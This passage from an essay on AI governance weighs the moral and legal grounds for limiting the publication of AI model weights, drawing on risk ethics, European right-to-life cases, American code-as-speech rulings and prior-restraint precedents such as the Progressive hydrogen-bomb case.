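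John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher who has defended a right against risk since 2009, argues that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps along a path, I can no longer walk there safely, even if by luck I never step on one. His account explains how a risk can affect someone who is never hurt and never learns of it. It works best for dangers that leave some places safe and others not. When people face a one-in-a-million risk wherever they go, it is less clear which option anyone has lost.

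Other replies to the paralysis objection treat risk as something people trade. Nozick describes Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because everyone gains the freedom to pursue their own ends. Drivers are also pedestrians, so the exchange is roughly fair, although Nozick notes that a child who dies young gains little from it. Publishing a very capable model fits this account less well, because few organisations can do it, while the risk may fall on people who have never used such a model. The public also benefits, through cheaper software and sometimes better defences, and the more widely those benefits spread, the closer a release comes to a fair exchange.

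Compensation is another way to make a risk acceptable. Paying everyone who is exposed would be too cumbersome, so McCarthy prefers that whoever imposes a risk pay only the people it injures. He argues that a guarantee of full payment compensates everyone in advance, without anyone having to calculate the probability of injury. But a publisher with no money or insurance cannot give that guarantee, and people injured through a downloaded model may have no evidence of whom to sue. Nozick recognized that a free society cannot forbid every uninsured risk, but he also asked why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom.

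He thought that people protected by a ban might also owe compensation to those it restricts. A person with epilepsy may be forbidden to drive without ever having hurt anyone, so those who gain from the safer roads should make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. But people owe nothing to a factory owner they stop from using a dangerous process. A small company that loses access to an open model falls somewhere between the two. If it has come to depend on the model and has done nothing risky itself, it is more like the person with epilepsy than the factory owner.

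### Two ways to expect 300 deaths

The third premise is about large disasters, which may not deserve special treatment. Suppose two releases have the same benefits. In Case A, the release gives each of 300 million people an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. In Case B, it creates a one-in-10,000 chance of an event that would kill 3 million of the same 300 million people, all equally likely to be among the victims.

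In Case A, the expected number of deaths is 300 million times one in a million, or 300. In Case B, it is 3 million times one in 10,000, which is also 300. Each person's risk is one in a million in both cases, because the event in Case B has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening and would kill one person in 100. But the possible outcomes are very different. Case A will almost certainly kill somebody, and there is a 95% chance that the toll will be between about 266 and 334. In Case B, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody dies.

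A utilitarian who counts only expected deaths must treat the cases alike. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains, utilitarians allow a large enough advantage to one person to justify a disadvantage to another, so they add up the totals regardless of how the losses are distributed. A utilitarian who also counts further effects can distinguish the cases. Three million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and might interrupt food and power supplies, while 300 scattered deaths would not. But then the expected harm is no longer equal, and the cases differ because of a fact about disasters that the example left out.

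McCarthy's scale gives the same result at first, since the same number of people bear the same individual burden in both cases. But the cases differ in whether the victims' families could be compensated. An insurer could pay the families of the 300 people in Case A. At only a million dollars a death, Case B would cost 3 trillion dollars, more than any publisher could guarantee. Someone who accepts risks only when the victims are sure to be paid could therefore permit Case A and forbid Case B. This reasoning assumes that money can make up for a death, which Nozick doubted.

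Contractualists ask whether an act could be justified to each person it affects, but they disagree about how to judge this. Some look at each person's prospects beforehand, and they find the same complaint in both cases, a one-in-a-million risk. Others look at how people actually end up, and they may find Case A worse because it is practically certain that someone in it will die and so have a complaint. Neither result supports the expectation that respect for individuals favours stopping the catastrophe first.

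A theory can also count large disasters as worse than the sum of their deaths. If, for instance, an event's badness is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2, Case B is about six times as bad as Case A. The exponent needs a defence, since it implies that a death in a large disaster matters more than a death in a small one. Also, a government following this theory that could prevent only one of the two releases would prevent the one in Case B. It would almost certainly let about 300 people die to avoid a disaster that probably would not have happened.

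The strongest reason I can construct within these theories for treating the cases differently concerns evidence, not value.

If each risk recurs every year, Case A produces about 300 deaths annually, and investigators who can trace them will soon know that something is wrong. In Case B, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the risk will kill no one in ten years, even though the danger is real. A rule that requires documented harm might work tolerably in Case A, but in Case B the first documented harm would be 3 million deaths.

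So the third premise is sound for dangers like Case B, though it leaves out much of what can happen between a release and a disaster. Police may foil an attack, a smaller incident may reveal a method, or defenders may repair software and stockpile vaccines. A government could wait for a foiled attack or a smaller incident rather than the catastrophe itself, but it would then have fewer options because nobody can recall the weights. The premise gives less support to limits aimed at fake sexual images or ordinary extortion. Those crimes do serious harm, but they happen often enough for a government to learn from them and change the rules.

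Case B also assumes its most important number, the probability of the event. If the chance were one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000, the expected toll would fall from 300 deaths to 0.03. A general forecast may give a regulator no good reason to prefer one figure to the other. Tests of the particular model can narrow the range, even if they never yield a precise probability. Limiting an act for its risk alone therefore still requires evidence of how large the risk is, even though no injury has occurred.

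### When a stranger does the harm

A published model usually hurts people only if somebody else decides to misuse it, whereas a chemical poured into a river can hurt people without anyone else's involvement. The model's publisher may reasonably say that the person who misuses it is responsible for the crime.

Nozick considered a principle under which the state may not prohibit an act that is harmless unless someone makes a further decision to do wrong. He saw that it would protect people who only make other people's crimes easier, for example by publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems. He thought the clearest candidates for prohibition are acts that could have no purpose except to help wrongdoers. He left harder cases open, and releasing the weights of a model with many honest uses is one of them.

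English courts have also hesitated to hold one party liable for another's crime. The European Court of Human Rights summarised several of their decisions in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). After the serial killer known as the Yorkshire Ripper murdered Jacqueline Hill, her mother sued the police for failing to catch him. The House of Lords rejected the claim. It was foreseeable that he would kill again, but nothing had marked Hill out from the many other women he might have attacked. In *Swinney*, by contrast, a thief took a document naming an informant, which police had left in an unattended vehicle. The document reached the man she had informed on, and she received threats. The Court of Appeal let her claim go ahead because the police had arguably taken responsibility for keeping her name secret.

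Both claims were against the police, so they do not settle what a software publisher owes anyone. But they suggest that a stranger's crime doesn't automatically end the responsibility of the person who made it easier, and that a special relationship with the victim matters a great deal. A publisher rarely has such a relationship with the patients of a hospital that an extortion gang attacks. If courts applied the reasoning in *Hill* to publishers, liability would be hardest to establish where there are the most possible victims. The threat of lawsuits would then be a weaker safeguard, and the state would have more reason to act before harm occurs.

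Moral responsibility is less restricted. A publisher can share the blame with an attacker, and its share plausibly grows with what it knew, how likely misuse was, and how easily it could have reduced the danger. Good reasons for publishing count in its favour. A company that releases a model after testers have seen it take over a network can foresee more than one that releases an untested model, although a company should not escape blame by refusing to test.

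The state can regulate without first deciding who is to blame. Mill would have a chemist record sales of poison even though the chemist has done nothing wrong. If a rule places only a small burden on an innocent publisher and prevents serious crimes, protecting the potential victims can be enough to justify it. The heavier the burden, the more it matters that the publisher is innocent and the attacker is hypothetical.

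### Two European judgments

European human rights law comes closest to a legal version of the argument. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has read it as requiring states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Two of the Court's judgments appear to conflict on how specific a danger must be before the duty to protect applies.

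In *Osman*, a London teacher named Paget-Lewis became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school told the police about him in spring 1987, and over the following months someone repeatedly vandalised the family's home. In March 1988, Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet and killed his father, Ali. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches its duty to protect life if the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost because a psychiatrist had found no sign of mental illness in Paget-Lewis, nothing tied him to the vandalism, and the judges did not read his vague threats as directed at the Osmans.

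English judges have treated this as a demanding test. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes a Court of Appeal judgment describing the required danger as "a very high degree of risk". The threshold is high because a court that finds a breach holds the state responsible for someone else's crime.

In May 1991, experts warned that a rubbish tip in Istanbul had no system to prevent a methane explosion. The authorities left it as it was, and in April 1993 it exploded. According to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey 48939/99 [2004] ECHR 657*, 39 people in the neighbouring slum died, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that states must have laws to deter threats to life, and that for dangerous activities these laws must cover licensing,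 operation, security and supervision. This duty extends to any activity, public or private, that may put lives at stake, even if the authorities do not know who the victims will be.

In *Öneryıldız*, but not in *Osman*, the Court thus required the state to act before it could identify anyone in danger. The rulings are compatible because they concern different duties. The Osmans wanted the police to search, arrest or detain a particular man. The Court pointed out that human conduct is unpredictable, that police resources are limited, and that a suspect has rights too, including the presumption of innocence. Rules for rubbish tips apply to every operator and involve no accusation, and engineers can work out in advance how methane builds up.

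The contrast is imperfect. In *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights also found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. Experts had inspected the site, and the authorities ran it and could have afforded a gas-extraction system. Nobody had asked the Court to hold a state liable for failing to act on a general forecast about waste.

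Releasing weights partly resembles both cases. A state can regulate the publisher's activity in general terms, as it can regulate a tip, but the harm usually depends on a stranger's decision, as it did in *Osman*. The 1991 report on the tip is comparable to a measurement of a model's capability, because it described a defect in one particular site without naming a victim or an attacker. If a European state had equally good evidence about a model, *Öneryıldız* would be the better guide to whether the state should have rules in place, and *Osman* to whether the police should have acted against someone who planned to use the model.

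Both judgments concern the minimum a state must do to protect life and set no upper limit on what it may do. A government can regulate a danger that would never have made it liable, so the judgments do not bar it from imposing a testing duty on publishers when the risk falls below the *Osman* threshold. The Court did insist in both cases that the duty to protect life must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. It did not have to decide how heavy a burden the authorities may place on a publisher, who also has a claim to freedom of expression.

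## Is publishing weights protected speech or association?

A government usually needs little evidence to restrict ordinary conduct. When an American law merely regulates a product, courts ask only whether legislators could reasonably have expected it to serve a legitimate purpose, and a general forecast of danger may be enough. The government has to defend a restriction on speech with evidence, however, and it may need a great deal to stop a publication in advance. The evidence needed to limit the release of weights therefore depends partly on whether a release counts as ordinary conduct or as speech.

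American courts have been deciding since the 1990s whether computer code is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The Third Circuit distinguished coverage from protection in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the latest appellate ruling on code. The amendment covers an act if judges must test restrictions on it against the amendment, and protects the act only if the restriction fails that test. A publisher can therefore establish that a release is speech and still lose because the restriction passes.

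### Encryption, DVDs and plastic pistols

In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could download it there. Daniel Bernstein, an academic who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, wanted to publish its source code without a licence. People write and read source code, and other software translates it into object code for the machine. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one.

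The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them, and check one another's work. Judge Betty Fletcher compared this to the way mathematicians use equations. She also objected that officials could hold up a publication indefinitely without clear criteria, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics also learned from it.

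The victory did not last. On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Later judges may find the withdrawn opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

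Peter Junger, who taught computer law in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. A district judge ruled that source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that what code does affects how strictly a court reviews a restriction, but not whether the First Amendment applies. It chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Because the government had just amended the rules, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were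 constitutional.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting software that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. They relied on a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, presumed that both source code and object code are speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. But it upheld the law and ruled against Corley, because the law restricted the software for what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader. The judges also said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense.

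The newest cases concern guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let people print firearm parts and a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. It first fought the State Department in a case the Supreme Court declined to hear, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company carried on after a settlement, and New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop in 2018. That November, the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

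On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against the company. It agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it does. Whoever claims coverage must show that the particular use of the code restricted by the law communicates ideas. Judge Krause rejected the comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without telling anyone anything. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, yet nobody has a right to teach it like that. She listed five matters for courts to consider:

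- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it
- who communicates through it, and with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

The ruling leaves open whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed lost because it had the burden of proving that the First Amendment covers its files, and its complaint listed file formats without enough facts for the court to tell what the files expressed. The company had declined the district court's offer to let it add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) still describes the ruling as somewhat encouraging for technology companies, since the court confirmed that code can qualify as speech.

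Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to adopt the approach in *Junger*. It points out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet courts treat both as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. It adds that under the five-factor test, a publisher of unfamiliar technology might need to supply expert detail before ordinary evidence-gathering has begun. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. A week later, the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) listed no decision on whether to take the case.

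A federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors on 27 February, about two weeks after the ruling, in a case that the gun-file publisher CTRLPEW brought against California's restrictions. The judge refused temporary relief because CTRLPEW had not pleaded enough facts. By May, CTRLPEW and its fellow plaintiffs were describing the files as digital sculptures and political satire, according to AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026). One design mocks the governor of Pennsylvania. An AI developer could likewise publish a manifesto with its weights, but that would not change what the weights do.

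### Numbers that nobody reads

In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso defends the broadest claim that free speech protections cover publishing weights. She argues that models encode knowledge from their training data and so communicate ideas. She compares releasing a model to publishing a book on how to set up a life-sciences laboratory, which nobody should ban just because a few readers might misuse it.

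The comparison overlooks how people use books and weights. A reader has to understand a book before he can build anything from it, but someone who downloads Alder, the imaginary coding model that broke into a practice hospital network, can order an attack without looking at a single weight. The Third Circuit relied on a similar contrast from a case about a mushroom guide. The judges in that case treated the guide as expression but likened an aeronautical chart to a compass, a technical tool that its user relies on.

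Researchers have a better argument, because they study weights to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check their results. Similar use of source code by cryptographers persuaded the majority in *Bernstein*. However, cryptographers could read Snuffle's source code, whereas researchers mostly have to run experiments on weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and that weights instruct a machine, much as object code does. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable code and discuss with one another, but probably not weights. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a developer from publishing Alder than from explaining how it trained Alder.

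Their use of precedent is weaker than their reasoning. They say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*, but according to the Third Circuit, the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on the question because it had no evidence about object code's expressive uses. The court in *Corley* presumed that object code could be speech between programmers. Their argument about use still stands, and in one respect weights have a weaker claim to protection than object code, because a person usually wrote the source code behind object code, while an automated training process computes weights.

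Another argument for coverage is that models generate speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a language model as that person's own speech, without treating the model as a speaker. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida case brought by a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, the judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

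Even if a model's output is speech, the model itself might not be. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983, so a government cannot freely single out the tools of publishing, but it can apply ordinary fire regulations to a printing works. A limit on Alder because it breaks into networks is more like a fire regulation, since breaking into a hospital's network is not speech, whether a person or a program does it. Developers also make choices that resemble an editor's, such as which political questions a model should decline, but a limit aimed at break-ins need not interfere with those.

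Under the Third Circuit's test, the First Amendment could cover one release of weights but not another release of similar weights. A university group that publishes a small model with a paper, so that colleagues can test a claim about how the model works, has a good case for coverage, while a company that publishes Alder for businesses to run has a weaker one. In the Sixth Circuit, the company could cite *Junger*, but that decision concerned source code and does not settle whether weights are speech. A legislature would be unwise to assume that no release counts as speech.

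### When a capability triggers the limit

If a release counts as speech, courts next ask whether the limit is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law singles out speech for its subject or message, and courts review it most strictly. A content-neutral law restricts speech for some other reason, such as the noise a loudspeaker makes, and usually faces intermediate scrutiny.

A ban on models that criticise the president would be content-based. A rule that blocks Alder for taking over the practice network looks content-neutral, because the regulator is responding to what the software does, as Congress did with the DVD tools in *Corley*. A rule covering any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would also be neutral, but less closely tied to danger.

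Biology is harder to classify. Suppose a regulator blocks a model because it explains to novices how to make a virus. The harm would come from a person reading the explanation and acting on it, and the rule would depend on the subject of the text, so it looks content-based. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about expert advice to terrorist organisations in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The government could answer that it is limiting a tool that supplies endless tailored help, and that anyone may still print the explanation in a book. It is uncertain whether a court would agree. If it did not, regulators could face the stricter test in biology, where a single misuse might kill the most people.

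Americans might challenge a ban on models from a particular country by claiming a First Amendment right to receive the weights. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, can't claim First Amendment rights for what it does in China, but an American who wants to download K3 might cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first having to ask the post office for it. The downloader would still have to show that K3's weights are speech.

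European courts could address the question of evidence more directly. Open Future relies on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows proportionate restrictions. Warso thinks lawmakers need "concrete evidence" and considers a precautionary limit on open models disproportionate. Her phrase need not mean an identified attacker or documented harm. The tests of Alder are concrete evidence about that model, but a ban might still be disproportionate if a short delay would be enough.

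### Working with strangers

People often develop open models together without meeting. One group publishes weights, another retrains them, and a third, perhaps on a different continent, finds a fault and shares the repair. A licence that required the publisher to screen everyone who receives the weights could shut out some of these colleagues because of their nationality. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, Junger similarly feared that the export rules on encryption would stop him from accepting foreign students into his class.

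The leading American case on freedom of association is *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984). The Jaycees, a civic organisation, gave full membership only to young men, and Minnesota ordered it to admit women on equal terms. The Supreme Court recognised a right to associate in order to speak, worship or petition the government, which lawyers call expressive association. The Jaycees had this right but lost because the state had a compelling interest in ending discrimination and the organisation could keep promoting its views with women as members. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result, would have given mainly commercial associations only minimal protection.

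Volunteers who build a model to advance a scientific argument or campaign for free software could plausibly claim a right of expressive association, but contractors who adapt a model for a retailer's sales desk could not. Many projects fall between these cases, with company engineers and unpaid enthusiasts working on the same files. Contributors could not claim the right merely because they enjoy the work and each other's company, since the Supreme Court held in a 1989 case about a dance hall that the Constitution contains no general right of social association.

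Even a group with a strong claim would have to show that the limit interferes with its ability to express its views. A ban on publishing Alder's weights would leave its developers free to meet, publish papers and lobby against the ban. The organisations that signed Nvidia's open letter in July 2026 were associating to express a view, and no limit on releases would have prevented that. A rule that kept foreigners out of a project's discussions would interfere much more directly. Foreign members living abroad generally could not claim the American right, but their American colleagues could argue that the rule restricted their own. So freedom of association is a better argument against limits on who may take part in a project than against limits on what the project may release.

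### Independence and distrust

Someone can doubt that weights are speech and still oppose limits on publishing them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, presented much of the case for this position to the Commerce Department. CDT (2024) warned that if a handful of closed providers dominate, they will decide what knowledge and expression people can get from AI, and so gain undue power over politics and culture. Companies that had built products on closed models told CDT's researchers that frequent changes to the models and their terms caused problems, and that built-in safeguards interfered with the companies' own stress tests. CDT admitted that openness does not always spread power, since Google strengthened its position with the open-source Android and Chrome.

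Free inquiry is another reason to publish weights. A provider can refuse access to a researcher whose findings might embarrass it, but not once she has her own copy.

Critics of limits also distrust the officials who would apply them. Officials who can refuse a release on safety grounds might use that power to protect a favoured company or punish an unpopular one. American officials who considered restricting Chinese models in 2026 spoke of both cyberattacks and the alleged copying of an American model, so a developer they refused might not know which concern led to the refusal.

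Supporters of limits can reply that none of these values depends on releasing the most dangerous capabilities. A clinic can keep patient records on its own machines, and a satirist can escape a provider's rules about politics, without a model that can take over corporate networks. Scientists can use much weaker models to study how models store facts. A limit that applies to only a few models would preserve most of the benefits of openness.

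This reply is strongest where a developer can separate the dangerous capability from the useful ones. A company might leave specialised virology out of a model's training data, and few of its customers would notice. This is harder in cybersecurity, because the skill that lets Alder repair a hospital's software also helps it find ways to break into that software. A limit on releasing Alder's weights could therefore leave businesses dependent on closed providers for the best coding help. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities also need models that have them. Staged access could provide those models, but the researchers would need permission to use them.

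The reply still leaves reason to distrust officials, because somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. A rule with a published test, a fixed threshold and a deadline would give officials less room for abuse than a general power to refuse unsafe models. It would also meet much of Judge Fletcher's complaint in *Bernstein* that the government could hold back a publication indefinitely without saying what standard it had to meet.

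## What must a government prove before it stops a publication?

If American courts treat model weights as speech, which is still uncertain, a rule that blocks a release would be a prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. But the Supreme Court has let the government restrict speech and association based on a prediction when foreign adversaries were involved. A developer's chances in court could therefore depend as much on which line of cases the judge follows as on how dangerous the model is.

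### A scandal sheet and a secret history

In 1927, a Minneapolis paper called The Saturday Press accused the local police chief of graft and illicit dealings with gangsters. The county attorney sued under a state law that let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. He did not have to prove the accusations were false. The publisher could save his paper only by proving that they were true and that he had printed them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

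In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state law that let a judge shut down a newspaper unless its publisher proved that its charges were true and published with good motives. The Court called this the essence of censorship and struck the law down as applied to the paper. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that a legislature with this power could make any publisher justify to an official whatever he intended to print. *Near* is therefore about who bears the burden of proof as well as how much proof is enough. If weights are speech, a rule that keeps them private until the developer proves them safe looks uncomfortably like Minnesota's law.

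Minnesota also argued that scandal provokes assaults and other crimes. The Supreme Court answered that a power to prevent publication would be a worse evil than the disorder. But it allowed exceptions, and the best known is that a government at war may stop a newspaper from printing when troopships will sail. In the terms used for AI models, this exception requires an identified attacker, the enemy navy, but not documented harm, because the government may act before any ship has been sunk.

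Forty years later, the government tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. It lost in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a joint opinion of about a page, the Supreme Court held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. In separate opinions, the justices disagreed about what would have met it.

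Justices Black and Douglas thought that no evidence would justify stopping a newspaper. Justice Brennan would have allowed it only in cases like the troopships, and perhaps for information that would set off a nuclear war. He complained that the government kept saying publication "could" or "might" cause damage, and he rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture". He applied this even to a temporary order that gives a court time to examine the evidence, so under his view a government could not avoid the rule by asking for only a short delay.

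Justice Stewart was convinced that publishing some of the documents would go against the national interest, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he also sided with the newspapers, at least while Congress had not authorised orders against publication. Mark and Scher, the AI policy researchers who doubt that the First Amendment covers weights, cite Stewart's words as the ruling of the whole Court. Only White joined Stewart's opinion, although later judges have relied on the phrase.

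Read literally, Stewart's test is very hard to meet. Neither a general forecast nor a measured capability is enough, because an evaluation can establish what a model enables but not that someone will surely use it. Even identifying an attacker might not be enough if the attack could fail. Documented harm from an earlier model would help, but the government would still have to prove that the next release would lead to the same result.

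The justices could demand such strong proof partly because a government that cannot stop a publication may still punish it. *Near* left libel suits available, and White pointed out that the newspapers might face prosecution even though the injunction had failed. Later punishment is a reasonable substitute for an injunction when the injury is a ruined reputation or a diplomatic embarrassment, but a much poorer one when the injury is an epidemic and the weights are already on thousands of machines. White was also reassured that governments seldom get the chance to stop a publication, because they usually learn of it too late. AI developers often announce a release date and sell access to a model before releasing its weights, so governments would regularly have that chance.

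### Incitement, and an international standard

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned punishment, not prior restraint. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence at a rally. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed (National Constitution Center, *Brandenburg v. Ohio*).

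The prosecution has to prove both parts of the *Brandenburg* test. None of the four grades of evidence fits the test neatly, because it covers the speaker's purpose as well as the danger. Identifying an attacker would help to show that a crime was imminent, but not that the publisher wanted it. A company that releases a model for drug research is not urging anyone to commit a crime, so the government would nearly always lose under *Brandenburg*, however alarming the model's test results. The test may simply not suit the problem, since the justices wrote it to protect people who argue for violence in the abstract, and a model can help with laboratory work without producing any such argument.

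Most countries have also accepted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 19 protects freedom of expression. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted that article in General Comment 34 (2011). Under paragraph 35, a state that restricts expression must show "the precise nature of the threat" in a specific and individualised way. The state must also show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate, in particular by establishing "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. The Committee's comments do not bind states as a court judgment would, but they carry weight as its interpretation of the treaty.

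Paragraph 35 comes closer than any of the American cases to requiring the specific threat that opponents of limits demand. It puts the burden of proof on the state, and a general forecast about AI would not be precise enough to meet it. Yet it does not require the state to name an attacker or wait for an injury. A government could describe precisely which dangerous task a model makes easier, for whom, and by how much. It is debatable whether the connection between releasing the model and the threat is direct and immediate, because a stranger would still have to decide to misuse the model and then carry out the work.

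### The hydrogen bomb article

An American court once stopped a publication because of the technical knowledge in it. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979, an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check the technical details.

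The officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's term for information about designing and making nuclear weapons. The Act forbids disclosing such data with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The department offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March and obtained a temporary order the next day.

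The magazine's lawyers argued that Morland had used material available to any diligent reader, and that the government was relying on conjecture in peacetime. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not make the country safe. The physicist Hans Bethe swore on the government's behalf that the article described the weapon's essential design and that, as far as he knew, no scientist outside the government's weapons programmes understood that design.

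In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren in effect assessed the article's marginal risk. He concluded that it contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in any public source. Other parts had already appeared in scattered publications, but he thought it took skill to recognise which facts mattered and put them together correctly.

Warren thought that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not believe it would let just anyone make one, since that takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. His example of a dead end was French physicists of the late 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, a mistake that no other physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, some 26 years after the first American explosion,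 so Warren thought a delay was valuable even if others would eventually build one.

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, and as far as he knew no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. If he wrongly allowed the article, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Voters can get a bad law repealed and a higher court can correct a judge's error, but nobody can bring back the dead. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

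If the possible harm is large enough, this comparison favors suppression even when harm is very unlikely. Let L be the loss from suppressing a harmless article, H the loss from permitting a harmful one, and p the probability that the article is harmful. Suppression has the lower expected loss if pH is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p is greater than L/(L + H). If H is 999 times as large as L, any probability of harm above one in 1,000 is enough. As H grows without limit, the required probability falls towards zero.

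Taken alone, the argument favours whoever can describe the worst disaster, and Warren never put a figure on p. He also compared the loss of a right with annihilation, although his findings supported only the claim that some country might get the bomb earlier. That would make a nuclear war more likely, but nobody had estimated by how much. His decision is more than an appeal to fear because there was evidence about this particular article.

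Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but it is doubtful that Stewart's wording allows this. Warren counted faster weapons programmes abroad as the immediate damage, so he did not have to show that anyone would use a bomb. He found that publication "could materially reduce" the time that certain countries needed to develop weapons, and he wrote elsewhere of a "likelihood" of irreparable injury. Stewart had asked for damage that would surely follow, and Brennan had objected to relying on claims that publication "could" cause harm.

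The government had the burden of proof, but the case was at an early stage. To get a preliminary injunction, which holds until a full trial, it needed to show a reasonable likelihood of winning. Warren worked from written statements and chose not to appoint his own panel of experts because he expected it would only add to the conflicting opinions. The evidence he accepted most closely resembles a measured capability. Experts had examined a particular document and judged what it would let a reader do. They had not identified a country that planned to use it, and an unpublished article could not yet have hurt anyone.

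Warren first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and people from the media, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had urged them to settle out of court, warning that a technology such as recombinant DNA might someday produce other means of destruction that should not be described in print. The offer failed, and Warren issued the injunction in late March.

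The case ended without a ruling from a higher court. Mark and Scher recount that another newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its suit. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive published Morland's article in November, according to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc* (2009). Warren's orders had kept it out of the magazine for about half a year.

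It is hard to tell from later events whether he was right, because a country that saved two years of work thanks to the article would have no reason to say so. The case is a weak precedent, since it is one trial judge's decision and other courts do not have to follow it. But it is the best evidence there is of how a judge might react to a credible claim that a technical publication could help to kill very many people.

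### Foreign groups and foreign owners

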